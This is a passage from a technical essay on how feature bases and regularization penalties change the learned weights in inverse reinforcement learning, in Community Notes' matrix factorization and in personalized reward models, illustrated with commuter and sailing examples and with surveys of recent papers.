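Random matrices of this kind can greatly distort the lengths of weight vectors. Every new feature is a positive mixture of all the old ones, so the new features tend to resemble each other. For example, suppose 0.9φ₁ + 0.8φ₂ and 0.7φ₁ + 0.8φ₂ replace the features φ₁ and φ₂. The rewards φ₁ + φ₂ and φ₁ − φ₂ have weights of equal length in the old basis. In the new basis, their weights are (0.625, 0.625) and (9.375, −10.625), so the second vector is about 16 times as long as the first. A bound on L2 length then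 strongly favours rewards that give the original features similar weights.

Maximum margin's error rose from 0.047 to 0.070, but this is weak evidence. If the bracketed figures are standard deviations and each mean covers 25 runs, the standard error of the mean for the original features is about 0.03, larger than the rise. Neu and Szepesvári averaged 25 runs for their graph of the re-expressed features, but don't give the number of runs for the table. On the same assumptions, the error for plain gradients rose by about five standard errors, from 0.001 to 0.026, although this rise is only about as large as the standard deviation between runs. Neu and Szepesvári report that re-expression slowed this method but that it eventually found good solutions, so the increase may mostly reflect slower learning.

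Comparing the methods with each other is less informative. It can't show how much of the gap comes from the L2 bound, because the methods differ in more than their norm. Maximum margin fits feature totals, which can be the same for policies with different action probabilities. The other three fit the action probabilities, which are almost exactly what the error measures, and they don't limit the length of the weights. Maximum margin already did worst with the original features, even though Neu and Szepesvári reported the best policy from its first 100 iterations, which gave it an advantage.

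Natural gradients and RPROP did no worse after the features were re-expressed in a different basis, although only natural gradients is designed to be independent of the basis. Combining the two methods gave much poorer results than using either alone.

### How natural gradients work

Ordinary gradient descent depends on the basis because it measures the size of a step by the change in the weights. The natural gradient method, which Shun-ichi Amari developed in the 1990s, instead measures step size by the change in the policy.

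At each step of Neu and Szepesvári's version, the program uses the reward defined by the current weights to compute Q(x, a), the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state x and acting optimally afterwards. It then forms a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ(x, a)), where a larger β means a stronger preference for the best action.

Next, the program calculates how the policy would respond to a small change in each weight. For a linear reward, a small increase in wₖ changes Q(x, a) in proportion to the expected discounted total of feature k after taking action a in state x. The program can compute these totals by policy evaluation, with feature k in place of the reward. Neu and Szepesvári prove that this works for almost all weight vectors.

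The responses form a matrix H, with one row for each action probability and one column for each weight. A small change Δ in the weights changes the policy by about HΔ, and the squared size of that change is ΔᵀGΔ, where G = HᵀH. Among all the steps that change the policy by the same small amount, the one that reduces the error fastest is

Δ = −αG⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the error with respect to the weights and α sets the size of the step. Ordinary gradient descent uses −αg.

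To see why the basis drops out, suppose that the features are Aφ, so the old and new weights satisfy w = Aᵀw'. The chain rule gives g' = Ag and G' = AGAᵀ. The step in the new weights is therefore

Δ' = −α(AGAᵀ)⁻¹Ag = −αA⁻ᵀG⁻¹g

Multiplying by Aᵀ to convert back to the old weights gives −αG⁻¹g, the same step as before. For example, if the analyst counts time in minutes instead of ten-minute blocks, g becomes 10 times as large, and each unit of the new weight is worth 10 units of the old one. Each step of ordinary gradient descent then changes the reward 100 times as much. G also becomes 100 times as large, so natural gradient descent cancels the difference.

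This argument requires G to be invertible and the two runs to start from the same reward. Under those conditions, *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) proves that linear changes of parameters leave the whole path unchanged, even with large steps. For nonlinear changes, the paths agree exactly only in the limit of infinitely small steps. Re-expressing features is a linear change, so given the same grids, demonstrations and initial rewards, natural gradients should have had the same error with the original and the re-expressed features, but the errors were 0.0051 and 0. Neu and Szepesvári don't explain the difference, which could come from different runs or starting points.

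If some change to the weights alters no action probability, G has no inverse, and Neu and Szepesvári use the Moore–Penrose inverse instead, which picks the shortest of the possible steps. The length of a step in the weights depends on the basis, so the policy update could too. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (van Oostrum, Müller and Ay, 2022) proves that the policy still moves in the same direction after any smooth, invertible change of parameters, although the weights may move differently.

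The commuter example shows both halves of this result. Because there is only one rating, the method is applied here to the predicted rating instead of a policy. With money in dollars, H is (2, 1), and G is the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), which has no inverse. Starting from (0, 0), the Moore–Penrose step points along (2, 1), and the weights end at (4, 2). With money in quarters, the step points along (2, 4), and the weights end at (1, 2), which is (1, 8) in the original units. The predicted rating rises from 0 to 10 in the same steps both times, but a commuter following the first reward would reject the slower, cheaper trip, while one following the second would accept it.

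In the grid world, Neu and Szepesvári measure changes in the policy across every state, including states the expert avoided, so the independence from the basis holds throughout the demonstration environment. Two rewards that lead to the same policy there can still lead to different policies in a new environment.

### Later experiments

Experiments that re-express reward features while keeping the span fixed seem to be rare. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites Neu and Szepesvári's grid-world study, published eleven years earlier, for the claim that accuracy depends on how the features are scaled. Later work has usually either tried to fix the scale or left the features unchanged.

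*MORAL* (2022) takes the first approach. It combines several learned reward functions, with weights learned from people's preferences. A prior limits the weights but not the rewards they multiply, so if one reward function has very large values, a single answer could rule out most of the plausible weights. To prevent this, *MORAL* divides each reward function by the absolute value of the total reward that its own expert policy earns.

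Dividing each feature by an expert's total is still a choice of scale. If an analyst divides the commuter's features by their amounts in the bundle, the L2 weights are (2.5, 5), as they were after standardization. The slower, cheaper trip then scores +2.5 points, so the recommendation changes from rejecting it to accepting it.

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, argue that pooling demonstrations from different experts can introduce accidental correlations into the learned reward, and that policies trained on it may then fail when the effects of actions change. They add a regularizer that favours rewards whose relation to good behaviour is stable across experts, and this improved performance under changed dynamics. They tested the effect of the regularizer but did not compare different bases for the features.

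Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why agreement with the expert's actions can be a poor measure of success. They use a sailing task, which Neu and Szepesvári had also used, with six features for the boat's direction relative to the wind and the delay from changing tack. The true weight on sailing into the wind is −100,000, and the other five lie between −1 and −4. One version of Neu and Szepesvári's policy-matching method chose the expert's action in 93.91% of states but had an average total reward of −416.44. A maximum likelihood method chose the expert's action in 93.87% of states and averaged −11.76, the same as the expert. According to Ratia and colleagues, most of the loss came from a few moves against the wind.

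The task also shows how much a feature's units can affect a norm. For maximum likelihood, Ratia and colleagues require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. The true weight on sailing into the wind then makes up 99.987% of that sum, and the other five weights share the rest. If the feature for sailing into the wind were 100,000 times as large, its weight would equal the smallest of the others. Ratia and colleagues kept the same features throughout, so their results don't show whether rescaling this one would have changed the number of costly moves.

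## When features are learned along with the weights

In the methods described so far, somebody writes down the features before fitting the weights. Many newer methods learn both the features and the weights from people's ratings, usually so that one list of features can serve many people, each with their own weight vector.

When the features are learned along with the weights, ratings alone can't determine the basis. If features φ and weights w predict a set of ratings, then by the transformation rule, Aφ and A⁻ᵀw predict the same ratings for every invertible A. Every basis therefore fits equally well, no matter how many people rate the options or how many options they rate, whereas with fixed features, more data reduced the influence of the basis in every direction the data covered.

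Suppose a program learns two features from the ratings of two commuters. In one solution, the features are time saved and money saved, and the commuters' weights are (4, 2) and (2, 4). In another, the features are time saved and the sum of time and money saved, and the weights are (2, 2) and (−2, 4). Each commuter's reward for any given trip is the same in both solutions. But the second commuter's weight on time is negative in the second solution, because saving more time while the sum stays fixed means saving less money, which this commuter values more. The cosine similarity between the two commuters' weight vectors falls from 0.8 to 0.32, so a program that groups people by their weights might group these commuters together in the first solution but not in the second.

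Such solutions fit the data equally well, so the penalty determines which one the program returns. In the simplest case, one weight times one feature value must equal 10. If the program penalizes the squares of both equally, it makes each about 3.16. If it penalizes the squared weight four times as heavily, the weight falls to about 2.24 and the feature value rises to about 4.47. With several features, L2 penalties on the weights and the features still leave the rotation undetermined, because rotating both together changes neither penalty. Which rotation the program returns then depends on its starting point.

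### Note quality and reviewer ideology

Fixing one of the features in advance doesn't necessarily fix its weight. A good example is Community Notes, the system that X (formerly Twitter) uses to attach fact-checks to posts. Volunteers rate proposed notes, and an algorithm decides which ones to show. At its core is matrix factorization, which explains a table of ratings using a few numbers for each row and each column. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, analyse this core. In its simplest form, the model is

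rating = q + u·v + noise

where q is the note's quality, v is its political leaning and u is the reviewer's ideology (negative for left, positive for right). Reviewers give higher ratings to notes that lean their way. If both sides praise a note, the model gives it a high q, while praise from only one side shows up mostly in v. The platform shows a note if its estimated quality is above a threshold.

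This is a weighted sum in which the features describe the reviewer and the weights describe the note. Each reviewer has features (1, u) and each note has weights (q, v). The first feature is always 1, and the program learns the second. If it subtracts a number γ from every reviewer's ideology, the features become (1, u − γ), which are mixtures of the old ones. The transformation rule then gives the weights (q + γv, v), and the ratings stay the same:

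(q + γv) + (u − γ)v = q + uv

A note's quality is therefore the rating it would get from a reviewer whose ideology score is zero, and the ratings do not determine where zero falls on the ideology scale.

Gamba and colleagues illustrate this with two notes rated by three reviewers. Note A has a quality of 0.8 and leans left (v = −1), and note B has a quality of 0.6 and leans right (v = 1).

| Reviewer's ideology | Rating of note A | Rating of note B |
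|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 2.6 |

Moving the zero point one unit to the right changes the reviewers' ideologies to −1.5, −1 and 1, and the qualities to −0.2 for note A and 1.6 for note B. Every rating in the table stays the same, but note B is now the better note. Any rightward shift above 0.1 reverses the order, because it lowers A's quality and raises B's by the size of the shift, and they started 0.2 apart.

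The full model also has a constant for each reviewer and one overall constant. Gamba and colleagues prove that five kinds of change leave all its predicted ratings the same, such as doubling every ideology and halving every leaning. Of these, only a shift in the zero point for reviewers' ideologies can change the order of the notes by quality. For any two notes with different leanings, some shift reverses their order. A method that uses only the ratings would give the same answer before and after that shift, so it cannot always recover the true order.

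The commuter's weights were ambiguous because data were missing, and a trip that traded time against money would have helped settle them. Here the weights remain ambiguous even if every reviewer rates every note without noise. This ambiguity would be harmless if the platform used only predicted ratings, but the platform decides what to show using q, which is one of the weights.

### Where the L2 penalties put the zero point

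The standard method adds L2 penalties to the squared error. Leaving out the constants, they are

λ_u Σu² + λ_q Σq² + λ_v Σv²

If the ratings have no noise and the penalties are tiny, the program fits the ratings almost exactly, and the penalties choose among the exact fits. The program can shift the ideologies by γ. It can also multiply them by a number τ if it divides the leanings by τ. The part of the penalty that depends on γ is then

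λ_u τ² Σ(u − γ)² + λ_q Σ(q + γv)²

The first term is smallest when γ equals the mean ideology, μ, since a sum of squared distances is smallest around the mean. The second term is smallest at γ = 0 if the notes' leanings average zero and are uncorrelated with their quality. The best compromise is where the slope of the whole expression is zero. With n reviewers, m notes and a mean squared leaning of σ², this gives

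γ = μ / (1 + (λ_q/λ_u) × (m/n) × σ²/τ²)

The value of τ comes from a second condition, that the total penalty on the ideologies equals the total penalty on the leanings.

The denominator is greater than 1, so the zero point lies between true neutrality and the average reviewer. Its position depends on the ratio λ_q/λ_u and the number of notes per reviewer. As the ratio grows, γ approaches 0 and the notes' order approaches their true order, although the quality estimates may shrink so much that they are of little use to the platform. As the ratio falls towards zero, γ approaches μ and the estimated quality approaches q + μv, which is the note's average rating. Because the penalties here are sums, adding notes without adding reviewers moves the zero point towards neutrality.

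If the average reviewer is neutral, γ is zero whatever the ratio, and the program ranks all the notes correctly. Gamba and colleagues compare this to Condorcet's jury theorem, which they say guarantees that a majority vote finds the truth when voters are unbiased on average. If the average reviewer is not neutral, the program ranks the worse of two notes higher whenever it leans further towards the average reviewer and the gap in quality is less than γ times the gap in leaning.

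In the three-reviewer example, the mean ideology is 0.5. With equal penalty strengths, the formula gives a shift of about 0.26. The exact shift is about 0.31, because the formula assumes that quality and leaning are uncorrelated, but here the left-leaning note is better. Either shift puts note B above note A. No other ratio of λ_q to λ_u would correct the order, because the penalty on quality is smallest at a shift of 0.1, where both notes have a quality of 0.7, and the penalty on ideology pulls the shift further, towards 0.5.

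### Simulated reviewers

To test the formula, Gamba and colleagues simulated 101 reviewers rating 100 notes. They drew the ideologies from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and varied its mean from −2 to 2. They then estimated the shift separately from the notes' fitted qualities and from the reviewers' fitted ideologies. With equal penalty strengths and a mean ideology of 2, the formula predicts a shift of 0.80, and the estimates were 0.72 and 0.78.

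Scaling all the penalties together had little effect until they became strong enough to worsen the fit, but changing their ratio had a large effect, as the table shows for a mean ideology of 2.

| λ_q/λ_u | Predicted shift | Shift estimated from the notes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

(The estimate based on reviewers agreed less well at high ratios, falling to −0.27 at a ratio of 10.)

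The shift also affected which notes ranked highest. The ten notes with the highest estimated quality had a total true quality less than 1% below that of the ten best notes when the average reviewer was neutral, and about 21% below when the mean ideology was 2 or −2.

These simulations generate ratings from the same formula the program fits, which favours the program. Gamba and colleagues also tried three other formulas. The zero point followed the average reviewer in all three, but in two of them the top ten notes fell 12% to 14% short even when the average reviewer was neutral. When reviewers could only rate notes as helpful or not, the two estimates at a mean ideology of 2 were 0.57 and 0.77, compared with a prediction of 0.79.

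They did not use real Community Notes data because nobody knows the true qualities or ideologies behind those ratings, so the estimates could not be checked. Their model has a single political dimension and leaves out much of the deployed system, including missing ratings and how ratings are weighted and filtered. The results give good reason to expect some shift if the real reviewers lean one way, but they don't show how large it would be.

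### Finding the truth or adding up preferences

Gamba and colleagues offer two interpretations of what the algorithm does, and the ratings fit both equally well. In the first, each note has a true quality, and a shift towards the average reviewer is an error. In the second, no viewpoint is privileged, and the score adds up reviewers' preferences. Setting γ to μ then ranks notes by how much reviewers like them on average, which serves the public only if the reviewers are representative of it.

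They lean towards the second, writing that the algorithm "natively performs preference aggregation" and recovers the truth only as a special case. They argue that when quality and leaning are correlated, a very low ratio still produces the average reviewer's ranking, but a very high ratio no longer produces the true ranking. This argument covers only extreme ratios. With equal penalties and a mean ideology of 2, the zero point moves only 40% of the way to the average reviewer, so the score is neither true quality nor average satisfaction.

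Settling the matter requires information from outside the ratings. Expert ratings of some notes would fix the zero point at the experts' viewpoint, and facts about a note, such as whether it cites sources, could help determine its quality directly. Another approach is to adopt a convention and state it. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) describes a variant that gives each rater a non-negative factor on the quality part of the model and uses a penalty to pull this factor towards 1. The paper states that its penalties and sign constraints "jointly select one representative" from a class of equivalent solutions. It reports that the result is stable in practice, but a poorly chosen zero point could be just as stable.

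### Personalized reward models

Reward models for chatbots increasingly have the same structure. The reward that person h gets from a response y to a prompt x is

r_h(x, y) = w_h·φ(x, y)

where a neural network computes the features φ for everyone and each person has their own weights w_h. Three groups proposed versions of this model at about the same time. They are described by Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. For a new person, the program keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes few comparisons. In one test, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted weights to 15 choices by each of 28 volunteers. The personalized responses then had a 67% win rate against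 GPT-4o's.

With enough comparisons, the data can identify each person's reward function up to a constant for each prompt, and therefore their predicted preferences, but not their individual weights. This doesn't affect the responses a program chooses using the weights and features together, but it matters to anyone who reads the weights as a description of the person.

Barreto and colleagues write that each learned feature can be interpreted as "a criterion used by humans to express their preferences", and that a person's weight on it represents how much they value that criterion. They test how well the model predicts preferences and picks responses that a person would like, not whether individual weights have this meaning. In their main experiments, simulated raters liked or disliked each of 13 known features. The model performed best on varied tastes when it learned 32 or more features,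 so these can't have matched the 13 one to one.

They also suggest adding handcrafted features for agreed qualities such as safety. This would help with interpretation only if the learned features could not mix with the handcrafted ones. Suppose a person has a weight of 1 on safety, s, and −2 on a learned feature, f. If the network learns f − s instead, the same reward is

s − 2f = −s − 2(f − s)

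and the weight on safety is now −1. As in Community Notes, the fixed feature has not changed, but its weight has.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that transforming the features by any invertible matrix, and adjusting the weights to match, gives an equivalent solution. They add an L2 penalty on the users' weights to stabilize training, and results varied more between runs without it. But a penalty on the weights alone can't determine the scale, since dividing every weight by 10 and multiplying every feature by 10 cuts the penalty by a factor of 100 without changing any prediction. The scale must therefore also depend on where training starts and when it stops. To interpret the model, they used GPT-4 to label the principal components of the learned features instead of the raw features. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal", and some matched traits used to simulate the users. Rotating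 the learned features would not change these components, but stretching one of the features could.

Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. This rules out many bases, but can leave more than one. Suppose two people have weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). If the program instead uses their two reward functions as the features, their weights become (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both descriptions satisfy the constraint, but the second makes two people with mixed tastes each seem to care about only one thing. *LoRe* evaluates the model by its predictions, but the later *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), which uses the same constraint, describes each feature as scoring a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality, and each weight as that style's relative importance. Neither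 the formula nor the constraint guarantees that the features will match distinct styles.

### Reporting only what the data identify

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's weights into a population average and a personal deviation. They then convert both into directions in the embedding space of an existing reward model, which represents each response as 4,096 numbers. Re-expressing the learned features in a different basis changes the weights but not these directions, so they report only the directions. They warn that a change of basis could give a single learned feature any degree of similarity to a named concept without changing any predictions. Their L2 penalty applies to the lengths of the directions, not to the weights, so it doesn't depend on the learned basis either, though it still depends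 on the coordinates of the embedding.

The population direction was stable across random starting points. Ten starts on a fixed split of the data gave directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but across different splits the similarity fell to 0.86. The personal deviations did not reliably improve predictions. On Community Alignment, with 200 people and a median of 225 comparisons each, removing them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. They did not help on PRISM either, a dataset of chatbot preferences from people in 75 countries. The method can find strong individual preferences when they exist. For simulated people with built-in differences, a person's own direction was 40 points more accurate than somebody else's. The real data could still contain weaker preferences, but an analyst who compared people's weights in these two models would be interpreting differences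 that did not improve predictions.

Bose and colleagues reported a clear benefit from personalization on PRISM, with 71.0% accuracy compared with 62.5% for a single shared reward. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore pick the preferred response from its formatting. When they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the existing reward model. They say private correspondence with the *LoRe* team confirmed that the error had affected the published figures.

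Even when the data identify a direction, we need to name it before we can learn much from it about people's values. Eldagla and colleagues compared the population direction with directions for concepts such as confidence and formatting, derived from contrasting examples written by a language model. The cosine similarities were only about 0.03 to 0.08. When they had two language models each write examples for six concepts, the directions for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.67. For repetition the similarity was −0.25, so whether the population seemed to like or dislike repetition could depend on which model had written the examples.

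## Penalties that do not depend on the basis, and what they require

Harris proved that a rule that uses only the features and ratings of the observed options cannot return the same reward in every basis. An analyst who wants a reward that doesn't depend on the basis has to supply something else, such as a set of other trips that the commuter might face. The analyst can then penalize the size of the reward on those trips instead of the size of the weights.

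### Penalizing the reward function

A reference distribution is a list of options with a probability for each. The average squared reward over it is

E[(w·φ)²] = wᵀΣw, with Σ = E[φφᵀ]

where E stands for the average. Each entry of the matrix Σ is the average product of two features, such as time saved multiplied by money saved. The L2 penalty has the same form, with the identity matrix in place of Σ.

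If an analyst replaces φ with φ' = Aφ, the matrix becomes Σ' = E[Aφφᵀ Aᵀ] = AΣAᵀ. The weights for the same reward are w' = A⁻ᵀw, so their penalty is

w'ᵀΣ'w' = wᵀA⁻¹(AΣAᵀ)A⁻ᵀw = wᵀΣw

Every reward function therefore has the same penalty in every basis. The misfit also depends only on the predicted rewards, so the penalized answer is the same too, whatever λ is. (Natural gradients use a similar idea, measuring a step by how much it changes the policy instead of the weights.)

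Listing a feature more than once makes no difference either. If money appears k times, the reward depends only on the total weight on money, and so does the average squared reward. Σ then has no inverse, and many weight vectors tie, but they all describe the same reward.

*A Generalized Ridge Regression and Convolutional LASSO* (2026) proves a similar result outside reward learning, for smoothing a time series. Penalizing the fitted trend gives the same trend in every representation, although the coefficients generally differ.

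### Two lists of trips

Suppose two analysts each draw up a reference list of two equally likely trips. Both lists include a faster train with features (1, 0), which saves ten minutes at the usual fare. The express list also includes an express bus with features (1, −1), which saves ten minutes but costs a dollar more. The tram list also includes a tram with features (1, 1), which saves ten minutes and a dollar.

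The commuter's weights still have to satisfy w₂ = 10 − 2w₁. The express bus is then worth w₁ − w₂ = 3w₁ − 10, so with the express list the penalty is half of

w₁² + (3w₁ − 10)²

which is smallest at w₁ = 3. The weights are (3, 4). The tram is worth w₁ + w₂ = 10 − w₁, so with the tram list the penalty is half of

w₁² + (10 − w₁)²

which is smallest at w₁ = 5. The weights are (5, 0).

| Features listed | L2 answer | Express list | Tram list |
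|---|---|---|---|
| Time, dollars | (4, 2) | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Time, quarters | (1, 8) | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Time, dollars four times | (2.5, 5) | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Money, sum of time and money | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |

All the answers are in points per block and per dollar. The L2 answer changes from row to row, whereas the other two stay the same. But those two differ from each other, so the trip that takes ten minutes longer and costs a dollar less is worth +1 point under the express list and −5 under the tram list.

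Standardization would not distinguish the two lists. The average squares of time and money are 1 and 0.5 on both, so dividing each feature by the square root of its average square gives (3.33, 3.33) for each list. The lists differ only in whether saving time goes with spending money or with saving it, and this difference appears in the off-diagonal entries of Σ.

Using the penalty amounts to assuming that every trip on the list is probably worth about as much as the usual train, which is worth zero. This assumption can be strange. Suppose the list contains only the original bundle and a trip that saves ten minutes and three dollars. The bundle is worth 10 points under any weights that fit the data, so the penalty can only shrink the value of the other trip, w₁ + 3w₂ = 30 − 5w₁. That value is zero at w₁ = 6, so the weights are (6, −2). The commuter again appears to dislike saving money, even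 though both trips on the list save time and money.

The analyst can select any reward consistent with the data by choosing a suitable reference distribution, unless all the ratings are zero. This follows from the earlier proof about bases, with M = Σ⁻¹, because Σ can be any positive definite matrix. Ordinary penalties also correspond to lists of trips. With money in dollars, the L2 penalty adds up the squared rewards of two trips, one that saves ten minutes and no money and one that saves a dollar and no time. The L1 penalty adds up their absolute rewards. If the analyst counts money in quarters, the second trip saves 25 cents instead of a dollar. An abstract published by MLconf, a machine-learning conference, similarly describes ridge and the lasso as special cases of "functional regularization".

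Choosing a reference list therefore gives the analyst as much freedom as choosing a basis. The advantage of a list is that it consists of trips, so other people can check it against a timetable and object if it includes tram trips that nobody in the city can take.

Averaging the absolute reward instead of its square also gives a basis-independent penalty, but it produces zeros in the options' rewards rather than in the weights. With the express list, the penalty is smallest at (3.33, 3.33), where the express bus is worth exactly zero and both weights are nonzero. With the tram list, every w₁ from 0 to 10 ties for the smallest penalty. The number of options worth zero does not depend on the basis, unlike the number of zero weights. Ng and Russell's L1 penalty on a table of rewards is an absolute-reward penalty with every state equally likely.

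In *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, Wu and Xu (2020) study which penalties of the form wᵀGw predict best when there are more features than observations. If the analyst tunes λ well, the best G in many settings is the inverse of the matrix that describes how the true weights vary. For commuters, using this G requires knowing how rewards differ between people before fitting one person's. As λ approaches zero, the best G lies between that inverse and the features' Σ, which minimizes the error from noise. Σ is much easier to obtain because it requires only trip descriptions, not ratings.

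### Using the observed data as the reference

The most convenient reference list is the set of options the commuter has already rated. If the rows of a matrix X are the features of these options, the sum of their squared rewards is wᵀXᵀXw.

This penalty has a Bayesian counterpart, the g-prior, which the economist Arnold Zellner proposed in 1986. It is a Gaussian prior on the weights with mean zero and covariance g(XᵀX)⁻¹, usually multiplied by the noise variance. A smaller g means stronger shrinkage. *Predicting Stock Market Crash with Bayesian Generalised Pareto Regression* (2025) lists invariance under linear transformations among the prior's advantages, and the textbook *A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021) introduces the prior with the example of changing a variable's unit to centimetres.

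*Fast Marginal Likelihood Estimation of the Ridge Parameter(s) in Ridge Regression* (2014) treats the g-prior as a case of generalized ridge regression, which can penalize some directions more than others. Ordinary ridge regression shrinks the least-squares estimate most in the directions where the data vary least. The penalty λwᵀXᵀXw instead multiplies that estimate by 1/(1 + λ) in every direction. *Augmented balancing weights as linear regression* (2023) derives both kinds of shrinkage from a single family of priors.

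Equal shrinkage loses the stability that ridge regression provides. When the commuter rated two nearly identical trips, a small change in one rating moved the unpenalized weights from (4, 2) to (5.5, −1). With λ = 0.1, the g-prior penalty divides both sets of weights by 1.1, giving (3.64, 1.82) and (5, −0.91), so the commuter still appears to dislike saving money after the change. A separate reference list restores the stability. With the express list and λ = 0.1, the weights are (2.99, 3.90) before the change and (3.00, 3.73) after it.

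The larger problem arises when the rated options leave a direction d undetermined. Then Xd = 0, so moving the weights along d does not change the penalty. For the commuter, the penalty is (2w₁ + w₂)², which equals 100 at every point consistent with the data. The weights (4, 2), (5, 0) and (6, −2) therefore tie, as they did without a penalty.

Baragatti and Pommeret (2011), in *A study of variable selection using g-prior distribution with ridge parameter*, point out that the g-prior's covariance matrix does not exist if some features are linear combinations of others or if there are more features than observations. They study a standard remedy, adding a ridge term. This makes the prior proper, but only the ridge term has any effect in directions that the data do not determine, so the commuter's weights again depend on the unit of money.

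Ham and Rothman also penalize fitted values, and in their simulations the method performed about as well as ridge regression. They recommend it wherever someone would use ridge. This is reasonable for predicting ratings of similar options, but it doesn't help interpret weights that the options do not determine. The same limit applies to the robust method in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016), which is invariant to linear re-expression. That method depends on the weights only through the errors on the observed data, so it cannot distinguish between rewards that make the same errors.

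### Where zero lies

The average squared reward doesn't depend on the basis, but it does depend on which reward counts as zero. For the commuter, zero is the value of the usual train. When only differences in reward matter and there is no natural baseline, an analyst can penalize the average squared difference between the rewards of two options drawn independently from the reference distribution. This equals twice the variance of the reward, so adding a constant to every reward does not change it.

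Forouhesh (2026), in *Gauge-Invariant, Parameter-Insensitive Regularization for Potential Recovery from Flow on Directed Graphs*, shows how much the zero point can matter in a related problem, recovering a score for each state in a network from the traffic between states, such as visitors moving between the pages of a website. In the simulated test, a state's true score was the probability that a visitor in that state would end in a conversion, such as a purchase, instead of leaving. Conversion scored 1 and leaving scored 0, so an L2 penalty pulled every state's score towards the score for leaving.

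Without a penalty, the rank correlation between the estimated and true scores was 0.81. With the L2 penalty, it was −0.45 at λ = 0.001 and stayed negative as λ increased to 10. With a penalty on squared differences between connected states, it stayed at 0.81 over the same range, so this penalty preserved the order the data already supported but did not improve it.

### Measuring a reward by its effect on behaviour

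Another way to measure a reward is by how much difference a person's behaviour can make to it. In a given environment, this is the gap between the best and worst expected returns:

max w·μ(π) − min w·μ(π)

where the maximum and minimum are over all policies π. Re-expression leaves every policy's return unchanged, so it leaves the gap unchanged. Adding the same number to the reward at every step also has no effect in an environment that never ends.

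Suppose the commuter can choose between the usual train, the faster train and the express bus. With data-consistent weights, these are worth 0, w₁ and 3w₁ − 10, and the gap between the best and worst options is smallest at (3.33, 3.33). If the tram replaces the express bus, the gap is smallest at (5, 0). The chosen weights therefore depend on the menu, as they did on the reference list. Different weights can also tie, because the gap ignores every option except the best and worst. If the first menu also includes the original bundle, worth 10 points, the gap is exactly 10 for every w₁ between 3.33 and 6.67.

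Another approach is to group all the rewards that predict the same behaviour and choose one reward from each group. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out these groups for the most common models of how behaviour relates to reward.

In problems with several steps, one source of ambiguity is potential-based shaping. Choose any number c(s) for each state s, and add

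c(s) − γE[c(s')]

to the reward for each action in s, where s' is the next state. Over a long run, the discounted additions cancel except for c at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The change can make individual rewards look very different without affecting any choice.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) picks one reward from each such group by fixing the average reward in every state:

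Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s)

Here μ is a reference policy, which gives a probability to each action a, and g is a number that the analyst chooses for each state. If μ always does nothing and g is zero, doing nothing earns zero. If μ instead chooses all actions equally often, the rewards in each state average zero. In medicine, records of outcomes under standard care could supply g. For an expert whose choices follow the standard model of noisy choice, exactly one reward satisfies the condition. A program can find it by estimating the expert's action probabilities and then solving a linear equation for long-run values.

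An analyst could instead choose the reward in the group with the smallest mean square under a reference distribution over states and actions. Both conditions apply to the reward function, so neither depends on the feature basis. But in a linear model, the reward that meets the reference-policy condition may lie outside the span of the features.

The choice of μ and g does not affect comparisons between two policies in the original environment with the same discount factor. The same work proves that using the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities as the reward gives the correct difference in value. The choice matters when the environment or discount factor changes, or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself.

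### Giving every policy equal weight

An analyst can average over all the rewards that fit instead of choosing one. This requires a prior. A common one considers tables with one reward for each combination of state and action, and treats every table with entries between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that this apparently neutral prior can favour some policies over others.

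Suppose a person lives in a town with one café and can move permanently to a town with two. Each café's reward is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the person barely discounts the future. Moving is best unless the first town's café is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time. The prior therefore gives moving a probability of about two-thirds before anyone has observed the person.

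Lazzati and Metelli replace the cube with a set in which each policy is optimal for an equal volume of rewards. To build it, they write the reward as

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s')] + A(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of state s under the best behaviour. A(s, a) is the advantage of action a, which is zero for the best action and negative or zero for the others. They put limits on V and A instead of on the rewards. The formula stretches the allowed values and advantages by a factor that depends on the policy, so they adjust the limit on V to cancel it.

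The policy with the smallest average loss over all the rewards that fit is the best policy for their average reward. Under the new prior, the values V are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they cancel in this average. In states that a deterministic expert visits, the expert's action has an advantage of zero and the other actions all have the same negative average advantage, so after rescaling, the average reward is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others. In states that the expert never visits, the average reward is the same for every action. For two models of noisy experts, the average reward is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes the action, in one case after dividing that probability by the probability of the most likely action. These two formulas require an expert who reaches every state and a sufficiently loose limit on A.

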